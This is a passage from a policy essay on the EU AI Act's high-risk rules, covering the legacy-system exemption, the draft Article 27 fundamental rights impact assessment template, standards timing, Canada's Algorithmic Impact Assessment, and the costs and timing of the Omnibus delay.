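A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

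This exemption could discourage improvements. Suppose a company sells its first sepsis alarm in July 2028 and later learns that the alarm misses infections in infants with heart defects. Redesigning the model could bring the whole system under the Act, while adding a warning to the manual probably would not. Medical device law would still require the company to deal with a serious danger, but listed uses such as exam scoring may have no comparable safety law.

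A new design duty, in force since 2 December 2026, bars providers from releasing a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers therefore have to consider the people depicted before anyone uses the product, and take into account foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards. A deployer breaks this rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such images.

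#### The template and the standards

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for the Article 27 assessment, which its AI Office had prepared with input from FRA. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to apply by 4 December to test the draft on their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will help them fill it in. An accompanying notice explains who must carry out an assessment, when, and how this relates to the provider's duties.

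CEN and CENELEC finished their draft of *AI Risk Management* in December 2025 and opened it for formal comment on 7 May 2026. Publication is listed for 30 March 2027, which would leave providers of systems with listed uses about eight months before their duties begin. Providers who follow the standard will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

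The March date may slip. A related draft on quality management failed its vote after receiving 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

### Schemes without the AI Act's duties

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and recommends assessments from design through to monitoring after release (ISO, 2025). The private company with CV-sorting software could therefore use it, although Article 27 would not require the company to do an assessment. But the standard is voluntary, so a company that expects an unwelcome result can choose not to use it.

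Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they want software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments must complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into operation, and they must publish the results. The first round can influence the design, and the second is a check that the answers still describe what the department built.

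The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels, each covering about a quarter of the scale. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its score. A system with a raw score of 54% would normally be at level three, but the reduction would lower its score to about 46% and move it to level two. The department could then let the software make the final decision. Its other safeguards might justify this, but someone should check that they work, because the department supplies the answers itself.

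The Canadian scheme has a clear advantage in timing, because Article 27 requires an assessment before deployment but not before the deployer signs a contract. But Canada's scheme covers only the federal government, so it does not protect someone whose bank or private employer uses AI.

### Does the deployer assess too late?

A hospital that assesses a finished product cannot change what the model learned to predict. If it has already paid for the product, it may also be reluctant to find a serious problem. Both are strong objections to relying on Article 27 alone, which a deployer could satisfy by completing the questionnaire the day before it switches the system on.

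Article 9 partly answers the objection by requiring the provider to consider fundamental rights during development. But the provider cannot foresee every deployer's circumstances, so a finished product can still be wrong for a particular ward.

A deployer can also refuse the product. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) argues that it must always be possible to halt or refuse deployment if a system crosses a red line or the deployer cannot justify its effects on rights. This reply works if the assessment comes before the contract. A hospital that is still choosing between suppliers can demand results for infants with heart defects, or make payment depend on a trial. If it has signed a five-year contract and dismissed the staff who did the checks, it may have a formal right to refuse but little practical ability to do so.

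ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, wants assessment to be iterative and to cover the whole life cycle. One deployer's findings could then influence the next version of the product. But this would help later patients more than the first ones, so it cannot replace an early assessment. Mantelero's guidance for EU-funded researchers builds the assessment into the design of a research project, which is one way to start sooner.

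*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that national authorities may exceed, whereas providers' obligations are the same throughout the EU. On this reading, a government could require public hospitals to assess a system before they invite bids for it. That would fix much of the timing problem without an amendment to the Act.

### Cost, paperwork and the case for delay

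Assessments cost money even when they find nothing. Suppose one costs €100,000 and remains useful for five years. That is €2 per infant for a provider whose alarm monitors 10,000 infants a year, but €100 per infant for a provider with one ward and 200 infants a year. Imposing the same duty on every provider could force small ones out of the market, including some with safer products. The Omnibus lets smaller companies use simplified technical documentation, and deployers can reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. Free tools also reduce the cost, such as the Catalan authority's, which Rijo reports is available for Windows, macOS and Linux.

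Making forms easier to complete doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Nahar and colleagues saw a team fill in its templates only after the work was done, and an automated questionnaire could make that even easier. The parts most likely to reveal something new, such as talking to affected people, are also hard to automate. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* predicts that public participation will need extra funding.

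Articles 9 and 27 do not apply yet, so nobody can say whether they will reduce harm. The Commission could learn more from its trial of the template by recording what each deployer changed as a result, how long the work took and whether anyone decided not to use a system. If most deployers changed nothing, critics would have a good reason to call the exercise paperwork. Still, a legal duty has one advantage over voluntary guidance, because an employee who wants time for an assessment can point to the law when a manager wants to launch.

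The EU justified the delay by pointing out that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Companies would have had to guess what the rules required and might have had to redo their work when the standards arrived. Regulators in different countries might also have reached different conclusions about the same product. These are good reasons to postpone detailed compliance checks, especially for small providers.

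Critics disagree about what should happen next. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive, and calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because it mainly bought time. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

The delay puts regulators in Collingridge's dilemma too. Waiting gives them better standards, but more systems will enter use, and the exemption for older designs will keep many of them outside the rules. The Omnibus would have protected people better if it had postponed the formal checks but still required providers to keep a basic record of hazards, affected people and design decisions from 2026. Providers can keep such a record without a finished European standard, and they cannot reliably reconstruct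 it two years later.

The legal dates matter less to a design team than its own schedule. A team that starts work on an exam-scoring system this month has almost a year before Article 9 applies, but it will probably decide in the first few weeks what the model will predict.
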